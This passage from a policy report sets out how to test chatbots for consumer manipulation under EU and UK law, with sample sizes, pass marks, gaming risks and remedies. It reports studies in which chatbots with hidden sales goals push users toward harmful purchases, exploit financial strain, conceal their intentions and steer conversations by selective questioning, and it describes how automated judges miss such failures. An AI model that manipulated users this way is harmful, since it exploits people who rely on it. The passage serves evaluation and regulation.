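It could question how realistic the choices were. Participants spent no money, chose among unbranded products and had little chance to check what the chatbot told them. A circumspect consumer might have looked for independent reviews. The experiment also shows that even a helpful chatbot with no secret goal can lead people to worse choices, as it did in more than a quarter of the purchasing decisions.

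Sabour and colleagues also looked for personal characteristics that predicted harmful choices. Lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful purchases. So were unemployment and greater trust in AI, but chance could plausibly explain both of those results. Because the study tested so many characteristics on only 233 people, it is much better evidence that ordinary people are susceptible than of who is most susceptible.

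### Small gains from personalisation

If people differed greatly in what persuades them, a chatbot that knew more about each person should be much more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with a model and rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

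Giving the models personal information added only 0.43 points to the effect on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. The information included people's initial views and, in some versions, details such as age and political party. By comparison, conversations with the leading models moved people by roughly 9 to 12 points relative to a control group. In one of the experiments, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect when they returned a month later.

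Instructing models to use facts and evidence made them more persuasive than any of the psychological strategies tested. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. That is a risk for any user who can't check every claim, so the average effect would be worth measuring even if no group were unusually susceptible.

Other research on personalisation is mixed. Jiang and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 debated more persuasively when it had personal information about its opponent, and another in which tailoring political messages added little to their persuasiveness.

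A small gain from personalisation doesn't show that everyone is equally easy to influence, either. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much more persuasive a model becomes when it adapts its arguments to each person. The same message sent to everyone could still persuade, for example, 40% of people in debt and nobody else. Their models also had information about people's politics but not about their rent arrears or recent bereavements, and a person may defend a political opinion more firmly than a decision about a loan.

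### When the standards would agree

If the lender's budgeting chatbot influenced people as strongly as Sabour and colleagues' chatbot with a secret goal, it would probably fail all three standards. It would push a large share of ordinary users into bad decisions, indebted users would escape the effect only if they were unusually resistant, and the lender would be profiting from people who had relied on its advice. A chatbot would probably pass all three if it ignored the hidden sales goal, as GPT-6.1 Sol nearly always did, and gave the lender no other undisclosed advantage.

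The average-consumer and vulnerable-consumer standards could give different results if the effect were concentrated in a few users, as Williams and colleagues describe. A chatbot that manipulated 2% of its users would look almost harmless on average. It would fail the vulnerable-consumer standard only if those users formed a group that the provider could foresee and the average member of that group changed their decision. Jiang and colleagues have shown that many models exploit financial strain when they have something to sell, but not whether people in financial difficulty act on those replies more often than other people do. If they don't, a test on ordinary adults may be enough for this purpose, although the same bad loan would still harm a poorer borrower more.

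Considering trust would change the verdict reached under the average-consumer standard if a recommendation had little effect on new users but a large effect on people who had followed the chatbot's advice for months. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot for several months before it made the recommendation, and comparing them with people who had just started. If length of use made no difference, as in De Freitas and colleagues' much shorter comparison, evaluators could measure efficacy on new users alone. A court applying fiduciary duty could still rule against the lender, because that duty prohibits an undisclosed profit from the loan even if the user would have taken the loan anyway.

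## Turning each standard into a sample, a measure and a pass mark

An evaluator has to test a chatbot three times, once under each standard, to find out whether the standards disagree about it. Each test needs a sample, a measure and a pass mark. No law sets these numbers. The tests below are this report's own translation of the legal standards, and a court could reject all of them. Their pass marks are only illustrations.

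The UCPD leaves room for a pass mark above zero. The European Parliament and Council defined material distortion as "appreciably" impairing a consumer's ability to decide, and accepted in recital 6 that some practices have a negligible impact. AI companies' thresholds help little because they serve another purpose. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, covers manipulation that could reasonably result in large-scale harm.

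### The effect on one user

Let e(u) be the rise, in percentage points, in the chance that user u makes the choice the provider gains from, compared with neutral information:

e(u) = 100 × [P(choice after the chatbot) − P(choice after neutral information)]

For the lender, the choice is taking the loan, and neutral information means the interest rate, the total cost and what the lender earns. If a user has a 20% chance of taking the loan after reading those facts and a 25% chance after talking to the chatbot, e(u) is 5. If the chatbot makes the user less likely to take the loan than the facts alone would, e(u) is negative.

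Nobody can observe e(u) directly, because a person who has talked to the chatbot can't also make the decision without having talked to it. A randomised trial gives some people the chatbot and others the neutral information. The difference between the two groups' rates estimates the mean of e(u).

A good argument can also raise e(u), so the system should fail the two consumer-law tests only if the effect exceeds the pass mark and the transcripts show something that could have impaired people's judgement, such as an invented deadline. The trust test doesn't use e(u).

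| Standard | Sample | Measure | Illustrative fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average consumer | Adults like the chatbot's actual users | Mean of e(u) over the whole sample | Above 5 points |
| Vulnerable consumer | Enough members of each foreseeable group | Mean of e(u) within each group | Above 5 points in any group |
| Relationship of trust | Conversations with the chatbot as the company deploys it | Share of conversations combining reliance and provider gain that have no good explanation | Above 1% |

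### Mean, typical user or share of users

An evaluator could summarise the effect on ordinary users as the mean effect, the effect on a typical user (the median of e(u)), or the share of users who chose differently because of the chatbot.

The effect on a typical user is the measure closest to EU law, since recital 18 refers to the average consumer's typical reaction. A few extreme reactions raise the mean effect but hardly change the median, much as the average-consumer standard leaves out very credulous people. However, a trial cannot measure the median effect because it never observes the effect on any individual. An evaluator can approximate it with the mean effect among the largest group of similar users, such as adults with no money troubles or recent crisis. The mean over all users is easier to estimate, and it is the more cautious choice when a few users react much more strongly than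 the rest.

A pass mark of 5 points is probably stricter than the law. If a court asked whether the typical user would more likely than not have decided differently, e(u) might have to exceed 50 points for a violation. A regulator could prefer the lower figure because 5 points among a million users means 50,000 extra loans.

The share of users who chose differently resembles a measure that American courts use. JLCom Publishing's *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012) explains that a company suing over a misleading advertisement can use a survey to prove that the advertisement deceived "a significant portion of the recipients". Survey respondents can report what they understood an advertisement to mean, but they are much less able to say what they would have done without seeing it.

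*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that a trial doesn't settle this either. Suppose 20% of people take the loan after reading neutral information and 21.78% take it after talking to the chatbot. The chatbot may have persuaded 1.78% of people and put nobody off. Or it may have persuaded 21.78% and put off the 20% who would otherwise have taken the loan. The trial would produce the same figures in both cases because it doesn't show what any one person would do both with and without the chatbot (*Path-specific harm decomposition*, 2026).

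If an evaluator assumes that the chatbot never deters anyone from taking the loan, the share is exactly 1.78%. This assumption is risky because appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion in Akbulut and colleagues' study. Kallus shows that information about the participants can narrow the range. It helps most when it predicts who would have taken the loan anyway.

### Choosing the vulnerable groups

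For the vulnerable-consumer test, the evaluator calculates the mean of e(u) separately for each group whose susceptibility the provider could have foreseen. The evaluator has to name these groups and record who belongs to them in advance, which fits the legal requirement that the trader could have foreseen the effect. Kallus also shows that the average effect on the worst-affected fraction generally can't be determined from the data, so the evaluator can't instead run one large trial and then look for the 2% of people it affected most.

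The lender could start with people whose records show missed payments. It could add people who have recently lost a job or a partner, because British law recognises such circumstances. A companion app would need different groups, including people who have used it daily for months. The evaluator should check that each person belonged to the group at the time of the conversation, since someone who was manic in March may be well by June.

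One British rule can be tested without measuring an effect size. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *European court considers "cognitive bias" when applying "average consumer" test* (2024), leaving material information out of an invitation to purchase is now a breach even if it doesn't affect anyone's decision. If the lender's chatbot offers a loan without stating its total cost, a tester can see this from the transcript alone.

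### Counting conversations for the trust test

A conversation fails the trust test if the user relies on the chatbot, the provider gains from the outcome, and neither the user's needs nor fair disclosure explains that outcome. The test combines the presumption of undue influence with the fiduciary rule against undisclosed profits, so the size of the chatbot's effect doesn't matter.

The scales that Sharma and colleagues used on Claude conversations are a useful model for identifying reliance. Their scale for treating the chatbot as an authority rates "you're the expert on this" as mild and "you know better than me" as moderate. They designed it to find people at risk of losing their independence, but equity also protects people who sensibly follow an adviser, so the trust test should count mild cases too if they concern the matter in question. The test should also use the account's history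 where possible, because the trusting user of the budgeting chatbot may type only "OK, go ahead" after a year of good advice.

The company's records should show whether it gained, for example through a commission, a sale of its own product or a longer subscription.

To check whether the user's needs explain a recommendation, the evaluator can rerun the conversation several times without the sales instruction. If the chatbot still recommends the loan, the loan may suit the user. This check is weaker if the lender trained the model to increase revenue, because the model would still tend to recommend the lender's loans without the instruction. An independent adviser would then have to compare the loan with others on the market.

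Fair disclosure requires more than a label. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue, a fifth of which they had secretly designated as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot instructed to promote these books, 61.2% did. When the researchers warned chatbot users about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, which was not a statistically significant drop.

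A lender shouldn't be able to justify a conversation just by labelling it "sponsored". The chatbot should say what the lender earns and show a comparable loan before the user decides. For a large loan, it should also suggest independent advice, as banks do under *Etridge*. Some users will still choose the lender's loan, and the trust test shouldn't count that choice as a failure.

### One chatbot, three results

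Suppose the lender's chatbot has an effect of 1 point on 98% of its users and 40 points on the 2% who are behind on their bills. The mean is:

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 40 = 1.78 points

The chatbot passes the average-consumer test, since the average effect of 1.78 points is well below the pass mark of 5. It would also pass a test based on the typical user, for whom the effect is 1 point. It fails the vulnerable-consumer test, because the effect on people who are behind on their bills is eight times the pass mark. Among a million users, the chatbot would produce 17,800 extra loans, and 8,000 of them (45%) would go to the 2% of users who are behind on their bills.

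For the trust test, the evaluator examines 10,000 conversations and finds 400 in which the user relies on the chatbot and the lender gains. Of these, 340 have a good explanation, for instance that the new loan replaced a more expensive one, or that the user knew about the lender's profit and had seen an alternative. The other 60 fail. That is 15% of the 400, far above the 1% the pass mark allows, so the chatbot fails the test.

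If the evaluator divided the 60 conversations by all 10,000, including those in which users asked how to reset a password, the rate would be only 0.6% and the chatbot would pass.

The users in those 60 conversations may have no money problems. If the lender stopped pressing people who were behind on their bills, the chatbot could pass the vulnerable-consumer test and still fail the trust test. A lender that disclosed its profit to everyone but kept sending midnight deadlines to people in debt could get the opposite results.

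### Sample size and oversampling

A small group is expensive to test. The smallest difference that a trial can reliably detect is approximately:

d = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of people who make the choice after neutral information, and n is the number of people in each arm of the trial. The factor of 2.8 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning the trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size if it exists.

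A trial with 10,101 participants, as many as in the one by Akbulut and colleagues, would have 3,367 people in each of three equal arms. A group that makes up 2% of users would have about 67 people per arm. With p at 20%, the smallest difference the trial could detect would be 2.7 points between whole arms and about 19 points within the group. A more exact calculation, which allows for outcomes varying more in the chatbot arm, raises the 19 to about 22. The trial would almost certainly detect the 40-point effect in the group, but a 10-point effect there would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time, even though it is twice the pass mark.

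The real study gave even less information about small groups. Akbulut and colleagues split their participants across nine studies with about 374 people per arm, so a group making up 2% of participants would have had seven or eight people in each arm.

The solution is oversampling, which means recruiting a larger proportion of a group's members than its share of users. Detecting a 5-point effect within the group takes about 1,000 of its members per arm, and a random sample would need about 50,000 people per arm to include that many. The evaluator then has to weight each group by its real share of users when calculating the overall mean. In the worked example, if half the sample came from the 2% group, the unweighted mean would be 20.5 points and the chatbot would wrongly fail the average-consumer test.

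The pass mark should apply to the whole confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data), not only to the best estimate. The system passes if the interval is entirely below 5 points and fails if it is entirely above 5 points. Otherwise, the evaluator needs to test more people.

Akbulut and colleagues' counts show how this works. In finance, 52.1% of participants staked their bonus after reading the cards, and 62.3% did so after talking to the model instructed to use manipulative cues. The rise is about 10 points (95% interval about 6 to 14), so the model would fail. In health, the share who wanted to consult an adviser rose from 20.4% to 21.4%. That rise is about 1 point (95% interval about −2 to 4.5), so the model would narrowly pass. These verdicts are only illustrations, because the cards were slanted and the provider gained nothing from either choice.

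Showing that a system passes can take more participants than showing that it fails. If the true effect on a group is 1 point, the evaluator needs about 1,600 members of that group per arm for an 80% chance that the whole interval falls below 5 points.

### Recruiting vulnerable people

Oversampling means seeking out people in debt, in mourning or in poor mental health and then trying to influence them. Google DeepMind (2026) wrote in March that it was still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations where users might be more susceptible.

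Leaving these people out, as Sabour and colleagues did with anyone who reported an illness, protects them during the experiment but not after release, when the company may learn about its chatbot's effects from their complaints. But the case for including them depends on whether they can consent. The widow can, though a conversation about her husband may upset her. A twelve-year-old needs a parent's permission and must be free to refuse. The man in the manic episode probably can't give valid consent until he has recovered, and by then he may react differently to the same offer.

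If the lender already sends messages at midnight, researchers can reduce the risk by stopping them for a randomly chosen half of its users, so nobody receives more pressure than before. This works only after release, and the lender shouldn't continue a practice it knows to be harmful just to complete the trial.

Tests run before release can use small, reversible stakes. Salvi and colleagues let participants keep their book or take $1, then told them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. When the chatbot had actively promoted books, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points after this disclosure, and most of those who had first kept their book kept it again. Offering the second choice was humane, but the result suggests that an explanation afterwards may not fully undo the influence. Akbulut and colleagues went further and required participants to pass a quiz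 about the study's real purpose.

A trial can also start small. An effect of 40 points would usually show up with fewer than 30 people per arm, and larger samples are needed only to rule out smaller effects. An independent committee could therefore check the early results and stop the trial before hundreds of people in debt had received the message, though the statistical threshold has to allow for these extra checks.

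Researchers can test the strongest pressure on simulated users, then decide which of the model's tactics are safe enough to try on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues gave their model more adversarial instructions with simulated participants than they considered acceptable with people.

The trust test avoids most of these problems because it examines past conversations or ones that testers have staged. But it raises a privacy problem, because people who trust a chatbot tell it things they wouldn't want an evaluator to read. A regulator could require model-written summaries without identifying details, like those in Sharma and colleagues' study, and let human readers check only the conversations whose users had agreed.

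### When no failures turn up

If an evaluator finds no failures in n independent conversations, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at 3/n, with 95% confidence. The rule is familiar from drug safety, where it also applies to subgroups such as patients of a certain age, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

With no failures in 10,000 conversations, the limit is 0.03%. But if only 400 of them involved both reliance and provider gain, the limit is 0.75%, which is still below the 1% pass mark. The evaluator needs at least 300 such conversations to pass any system. If they make up 4% of all traffic, that means collecting 7,500 conversations in total. The 300 also have to be independent, so 300 versions of one question about boiler loans would not qualify.

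The rule works only if the evaluator would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to chatbots, especially how long the study lasted, because a user may trust a chatbot for a year before the loan comes up.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) gives an example of poor detection. It compares an automated quality check with a full human review for a chatbot that took food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, the automated check flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. By the rule of three, an evaluator who relied on the automated check would have put the failure rate at 3% or less.

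The judge model had often detected the defects, but its scoring scheme had no category for most of them. The final check didn't use its scores and tested only for crashes and violations of a few fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues also found that automated judging worked best on errors within a single reply and worst on errors that depended on earlier turns. Reliance usually develops over many turns, so the trust test needs a category for it and a judge that reads the whole conversation.

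### Gaming, false alarms and misses

A provider can pass the average-consumer test by adding people who have no use for a loan to the sample, or by making the "neutral" information so persuasive that the chatbot adds little to its effect. An independent evaluator should therefore choose both the sample and the neutral information.

The test can also raise false alarms. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, participants chose sponsored books more often with the chatbot than with the search engine, by 39 percentage points. But when offered $1 in place of their book, the two groups were about equally likely to keep the book, so there is no clear evidence that the promotion left chatbot users with books they valued less. The effect alone therefore shouldn't fail a system. But asking people whether they felt manipulated would miss a great deal. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its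 intentions, 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

The easiest way to game the vulnerable-consumer test is to define the groups broadly. Suppose the lender replaces "people behind on their bills" with "people who owe money", a group that makes up 20% of users and includes everyone in the original 2%. If the effect is 40 points for the original 2% and 1 point for the other 18%, the average for the new group is 4.9 points, and the chatbot passes.

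Small groups also cause errors when nobody is cheating. With 67 people per arm and a 20% baseline, a chatbot with no effect on the group would appear to have an effect above 5 points about 23% of the time by chance. One with a true effect of 10 points would appear to have an effect below 5 points about 25% of the time. Using the confidence interval prevents most of these mistakes but leaves many results inconclusive. An evaluator who tests dozens of groups should also widen the intervals, because otherwise one of the groups may well fail by chance.

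A provider could game the trust test by controlling which needs come up in conversation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines this kind of steering in simulated shopping agents, without human participants. The lender's chatbot, for example, could ask how soon the user needs the money but never ask about savings. The transcript would seem to show that a fast, expensive loan met the user's needs. Evaluators should check both which obvious questions the chatbot left out and whether its answer fits what the user told it.

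The tester's habits can hide a failure too. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) follows up an experiment in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper tests four prompts that an ordinary user could add to avoid the sponsored recommendation. The most effective one cut the rate of such recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. A professional tester who routinely asks for a comparison table might never see the problem. Testers should write as trusting users do and ask what to buy.

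False alarms in the trust test often come from missing context. A loan may look inexplicable because the user gave the reason for it, a broken boiler, in an earlier conversation. The provider should have a chance to supply that context before the evaluator counts the conversation as a failure.

Judge models make mistakes in both directions. Akbulut and colleagues' judge for manipulative cues was right on 94.8% of clear examples but only 57.3% of a set of difficult ones. An unexplained loan is likely to be a difficult case. Sharma and colleagues' ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is accurate enough for studying trends, but a one-level error can change whether a conversation counts as reliance.

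If the evaluator knows how often the judge errs, the failure rate can be corrected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a formula for accuracy, which for failures becomes:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a judge model, rather than a person, flagged the 60 conversations out of 400. If it detects 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound conversations, the corrected rate is (0.15 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 13.3%, which is about 53 conversations. If it detects only half of real failures, the corrected count is about 89 conversations. To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample that includes conversations the judge didn't flag. If the judge flags nothing, the formula can't recover the true rate, and the evaluator has to rely on the human readers' findings.

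## Burden of proof, remedies and liability under each standard

To be released from a loan, a borrower has to prove certain facts about their own case; it isn't enough that the lender's chatbot fails the trust test. A regulator who wants to fine the lender has to prove different facts, and may not need to mention any particular borrower.

| Legal route | Who acts | What they have to prove | What the loser owes |
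|---|---|---|---|
| Average consumer (UCPD) | Authorities, consumer groups and competitors; harmed consumers for their own losses | Usually a lack of diligence and likely material distortion | An end to the practice, a fine, compensation or other remedies |
| Vulnerable consumer (UCPD) | The same | The same, but for a group's average member, and that the trader could foresee the effect | The same |
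| AI Act ban | National market surveillance authorities | A banned technique or exploited vulnerability, material distortion, and actual or likely significant harm | A fine |
| Undue influence (presumed) | The person who relied | Trust, and a transaction that calls for an explanation; the other side must then answer | The return of what it received |
| Fiduciary duty | The person owed loyalty | The duty, and a conflict of interest or a profit; the fiduciary must then prove informed consent | The profit, or compensation |

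### Orders and fines under the UCPD

Article 11 of the UCPD requires every EU country to have a court or authority that can order a trader to stop an unfair practice. Consumer organisations and competitors can start a case too. A rival bank might be the first to complain about the midnight messages, because it loses customers to them.

Under national law, the side that alleges a breach normally has to prove it. Under Article 12, however, a court or authority can require the trader to prove that a factual claim is accurate, and can treat the claim as false if the evidence is missing or inadequate. The lender might therefore have to prove that its rate ended at midnight, but it would not have to prove that the message left indebted users able to think clearly.

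An order to stop leaves the lender with what it has already earned. *Directive (EU) 2019/2161 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which amended the UCPD, responded to large differences between national penalties. When several countries take coordinated action against a trader, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in those countries. The criteria for setting the actual fine include the scale and duration of the infringement, what the trader gained, and whether it has compensated consumers.

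The Commission can't impose any of these fines itself. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026), it currently only helps national authorities coordinate. The DFA and a parallel revision of the rules on cooperation would let it investigate large cross-border cases and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a companion-app company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion, including €200 million in the EU countries concerned, the maximum fine under the present rules must be at least €8 million. Under the proposal, the Commission could fine it up to €60 million.

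According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, these powers are the real reason for replacing a directive with a regulation, because the Commission can enforce only directly applicable law. The powers would cover "widespread infringements with a Union dimension", which under the current cooperation rules means harm in at least two-thirds of EU countries that together have at least two-thirds of the EU population. A lender that operates in one country would still answer to its national authority. It might also face stricter national rules, since the proposal keeps an exception for financial services.

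Higher fines don't make a case easier to prove. Domínguez de Olazábal points out that the law often already prohibited deceptive designs, but they spread anyway while regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. The vulnerable-consumer standard makes that assessment longer, because regulators also have to define the vulnerable group and show that the trader could have foreseen the effect on it.

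### Remedies for one borrower

Article 11a, which the 2019 directive added to the UCPD, gives harmed consumers access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or termination of the contract. Each country sets the conditions and may consider how serious the practice was and how much damage the consumer suffered. For an overpriced loan, a price reduction might bring the interest down to what a comparable lender charges.

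A regulator can rely on the likely effect on a hypothetical consumer, but a borrower who wants compensation would normally have to show that the practice caused their own loss. A randomised trial can help prove this. Suppose 20% of people who are behind on their bills take the loan after reading neutral information, and 60% take it after talking to the chatbot. At least 40 of every 60 people who borrowed after talking to the chatbot (67%) did so because of it. A court could therefore find that the chatbot more likely than not persuaded any given borrower in that group.

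Across all users, the guaranteed minimum share is only 1.78 out of 21.78, or 8%. The true share could be higher, but the borrower couldn't prove that from the trial. American courts use similar reasoning in toxic chemical cases, where claimants often try to show that exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease. An evaluation that reports only the average effect would leave an indebted borrower without this evidence.

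Few people would go to court over a $20 subscription, but a 2020 EU directive lets approved consumer organisations sue on behalf of many people at once, including for breaches of the UCPD and the AI Act. Some losses will still never reach a court. The Commission estimates that its new consumer package could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, but that includes the value of lost time, which hardly anyone would sue over.

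### Fines under the AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest fines are for the practices banned by Article 5. Under Article 99, a company that breaches the ban may have to pay up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Authorities consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently, whether it reported the breach and what it did to reduce the harm.

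Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the AI Act gives a manipulated user no right to compensation. The user has to seek compensation under another law, such as Article 11a of the UCPD.

### Returning the loan and the profit

A user who relied on the chatbot can ask a court for rescission, which undoes the transaction so that each side gives back what it received. Suppose the user borrowed £5,000 and has paid £1,000 in interest and fees. After rescission they would owe £4,000, though the court could add a reasonable charge for the use of the money. The user can lose the right to rescission by waiting too long, as Miss Allcard did, or by choosing to keep the loan after learning what the lender earned from it.

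For a breach of fiduciary duty, the user can ask for an account of profits, in which the court orders the fiduciary to hand over what it gained. In *FHR European Ventures v Cedar Capital Partners* (2014), an agent helped clients buy a hotel and took a €10 million commission from the seller without the clients' informed consent. The UK Supreme Court held that the commission belonged to the clients. If the AI agent that bought an item for $450 had earned its company $10 from the seller, and the company owed the user a fiduciary duty, the user could claim the $10 without showing that a cheaper item existed. They could instead claim compensation for the $25 they overpaid.

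Courts may let a fiduciary who has to give up profits keep some payment for useful work. In the 1980s, the Court of Appeal set aside contracts that the singer Gilbert O'Sullivan had signed with his management companies. The companies had to account for their profits but could keep reasonable payment for their work on O'Sullivan's career. A lender whose chatbot had given a year of good budgeting advice might ask for a similar allowance.

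None of these remedies requires significant harm. In *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1993), the House of Lords held that a victim of actual undue influence doesn't have to show that the transaction was disadvantageous. A claimant who relies on the presumption of undue influence has to show a little more, because the transaction must call for an explanation, but a large gift can do so without ruining the giver. One plausible reason the AI Act does require significant harm is that a fine of 7% of turnover punishes a company, while rescission and an account of profits only take back what it should not have gained.

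But it is difficult to prove that a lender owed a duty of loyalty. In *Hopcraft v Close Brothers* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered three customers whose car dealers had arranged loans for them and taken commission from the lenders. The court found no fiduciary duty, because the dealers were selling cars in their own interest and had never undertaken to be loyal to their customers. The lender with the budgeting chatbot would make the same argument. A user of "your personal money coach" has a better answer to it than a car buyer, because the name suggests the company has taken the user's side.

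One of the three customers still won, under the Consumer Credit Act 1974, because the relationship with the lender was unfair. The undisclosed commission was 55% of the total charge for credit, and the paperwork gave the false impression that the dealer was choosing freely from a panel of lenders. The court ordered the lender to pay the customer the amount of the commission, plus interest.

### Proposals to reverse the burden of proof

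The Consumer Credit Act also reverses the burden of proof. Once a borrower alleges an unfair relationship, the lender has to prove that it was fair. This would help a British user of the lender's chatbot, but not a user of a companion app.

EU attempts to do something similar for AI have had mixed results. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault caused an AI system's harmful output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025) describes a Commission consultation that year on reversing the burden of proof in consumer cases where consumers or authorities have disproportionate difficulty getting information about a trader's wrongdoing.

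Whatever Parliament and Council decide about that idea, authorities would have less to prove if a company broke one of the DFA's specific digital rules. But those rules may not cover a chatbot's gradual influence over a trusting user.

Reversing the burden of proof is easiest to justify for facts that only the company knows. The lender can easily disclose the chatbot's sales instructions, the commission it earns and the reward it used in training. Proving that a conversation did not weaken a borrower's judgement would be much harder, even for an honest lender with complete logs.

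### When one company trains the model and another sets the sales goal

Suppose a developer supplies a general-purpose model and the lender instructs it to promote the expensive loan. Under the UCPD, the lender is the obvious defendant because it is the trader selling to consumers. The definition of a trader also includes anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf, but a developer that only supplies the model probably doesn't qualify. The AI Act's ban can apply to both companies.

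Marks would hold the deployer responsible for a betrayal of trust because it put the system in front of the user. The provider could still be liable if it helped dishonestly. In *Royal Brunei Airlines v Tan* (1995), the Privy Council held that a person who dishonestly assists a breach of trust is liable for the loss. By analogy, a provider would be at risk if it knowingly tuned a model to hide a lender's commission from users who relied on the lender's advice. A provider that supplied a general-purpose model and prohibited such use would probably be safe.

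These rules don't settle how to divide responsibility when both companies contributed. Comparing models could help, because Jiang and colleagues found that models respond very differently to a hidden sales goal. If one model exploited people in debt under the lender's instruction and most others given the same instruction did not, the provider's training would explain much of the behavior. If nearly every model did so, the instruction would be the better explanation. In both cases, a lender that noticed the pattern in its sales and carried on would share the responsibility.

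No law prescribes this comparison, but it would give the companies a better basis for arguing over liability than whose name is on the app. They can also agree by contract which of them ultimately pays, although the contract doesn't bind the user.

### Evaluation results as evidence

Neither the UCPD nor Article 5 of the AI Act specifies what weight a manipulation evaluation should have in court, so its effect can only be inferred. A published subgroup result would be strong evidence that a company could foresee harm. The lender could hardly argue that it had no reason to expect harm to people behind on their bills after reporting a 40-point effect on them.

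Another company's results may also count, because the foreseeability test is objective. Anyone selling loans through a chatbot can now read that many models with a hidden sales goal use financial strain as a selling point.

A pass on the average-consumer test should help a company show professional diligence, particularly if competent competitors run similar tests, since diligence depends partly on honest market practice. But the pass covers only the chatbot version, instructions and kinds of users that the evaluator tested, so it would not cover the midnight message if the lender added it afterwards. A pass is also no defence to a fiduciary claim over an undisclosed commission.

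A company may still prefer not to run a subgroup study, because the study costs money and a bad result gives claimants' lawyers a useful document. Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a related problem. It generally bars claimants from using a later safety improvement to prove negligence or a defect, so a company doesn't weaken its legal position by fixing its product. Courts usually don't extend this protection to the investigation that revealed the problem.

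Legislators could make manipulation tests inadmissible too, but victims would then lose some of their best evidence. It would be better to require every company that sells through a chatbot to run subgroup tests, so that none benefits from avoiding them, and to reduce fines for companies that act on the results. The criteria for fines under both the UCPD and the AI Act already allow such reductions.

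### The new Product Liability Directive

Product liability law gives companies another reason to test. The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

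Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This person resembles the average consumer, because the test is what people are entitled to expect rather than what the claimant expected. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the group for which the product is intended. A companion app for teenagers would have to be safe for teenagers. People in a manic episode who use a general-purpose chatbot have a weaker argument, because the chatbot isn't intended for them in particular, though their use of it may be foreseeable.

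The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover an expensive loan, so the lender's customers could claim only if the chatbot had also caused damage that it does cover, such as a depressive illness.

The rules on evidence are generous to people who can claim. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the company has to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if it doesn't. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. It is an open question whether the AI Act's ban on manipulation is such a requirement. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

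A company can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. This defence is objective, so a company that never ran an available subgroup test would probably lose the defence if that test would have revealed the defect.

The directive also covers products made by several companies more fully than consumer law does. A deployer that puts its own name on a chatbot counts as the manufacturer, and the model's developer can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The injured person can claim the full amount from either, and neither can exclude that liability by contract. The developer has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the deployer's product or from the deployer's instructions to the developer. The lender's hidden sales goal is an instruction to the model rather than to the developer, so the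 developer would probably have to argue that the goal is part of the chatbot's design.

### Negligence and the foreseeable user

Negligence requires fault, but it can protect vulnerable people whom a product was not made for. In *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1964), workmen laid a hammer across a pavement to keep people away from a trench. Sighted pedestrians could see it, but a blind man tripped over it and lost his hearing. The House of Lords found the board liable because it should have expected blind people to use the pavement, although only about one person in 500 was blind. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 of the Claude conversations they studied, so a chatbot company could not easily dismiss such users as too rare to consider.

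English negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss. *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963) established an exception for careless statements when the speaker has assumed responsibility for them and the other person has reasonably relied on them. A money coach's user could try to claim under this exception, since these conditions resemble the relationship of trust in undue influence. But the bank in *Hedley Byrne* avoided liability because it gave its information "without responsibility", so a clear disclaimer may matter more here than in an undue influence case.

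### American lawsuits over companion chatbots

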